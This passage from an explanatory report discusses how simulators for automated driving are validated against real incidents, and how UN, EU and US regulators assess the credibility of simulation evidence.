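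If the simulator reproduced all eleven incidents, its miss rate for such events could be as high as 24 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The true limit is probably higher, because the three incidents on November 9 seem to have happened at the same road closure and so are not fully independent tests.

The closed-lane incidents mainly test whether a simulator reproduces what the car's sensors detect and how its software responds. The bus crash would be a better test of predicted behaviour. Engineers would start a world model just after the bus's rear section hid the front one and began to slow, without giving it data on what the bus did next. If the bus kept moving in nearly every rollout, the model would be making the same wrong prediction as Cruise's software. Once developers use an incident for training, it no longer counts as an independent test, so a company has to keep some of its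 most informative failures out of its training data, at least for a while.

### What regulators require

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria and that the system drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also monitor their vehicles after release (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle rules, lists one of the two adopted texts as UN Regulation 185, for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. The other is a global technical regulation, and the proposal for it combined virtual, track and road testing with a documented safety case (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

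An amendment that GlobalAutoRegs dates to June 10 would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. This would help an assessor notice, for example, that a simulator can't show hidden road users. It wouldn't reveal an assumption that has passed unnoticed into the simulator's results, because a company can list only the limitations it knows about.

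The technical details are still unsettled. A draft guidance document listed by GlobalAutoRegs covers how to assess a simulation's credibility, and its drafters planned to revise it for a meeting in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that participants at a May workshop on using virtual testing more widely in vehicle rules had yet to agree on safety margins and credibility levels.

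The European Union set its own criteria for simulations in 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving systems. A manufacturer must show what its simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the conditions the vehicle will drive in. These requirements are sensible, but the result depends on which real data the manufacturer chooses. A simulator could reproduce thousands of ordinary drives accurately and still miss most crashes. An assessor could guard against this by also asking for collision recall on real crash videos and a comparison of fast and slow passes of a hidden car.

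US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, as Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* explains. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* notes that those standards mainly assume a human driver. The standards set no credibility test for simulators. NHTSA lists validating simulation models as a research topic, and its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) asks for comments on guidance for exempting automated vehicles from existing rules. The US government supported the UN work and said it would publish the draft technical regulation for comment.

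For now, NHTSA acts mostly through investigations and recalls, after something has gone wrong. In a 2026 letter to developers, it called failures around emergency workers a "functional insufficiency" rather than a rare edge case. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the letter sets no performance standard. NHTSA told developers to bring their proposed solutions to meetings with the agency. Developers could therefore offer simulated tests as evidence without having to show that the simulator produces these failures as often as they occur on real roads.
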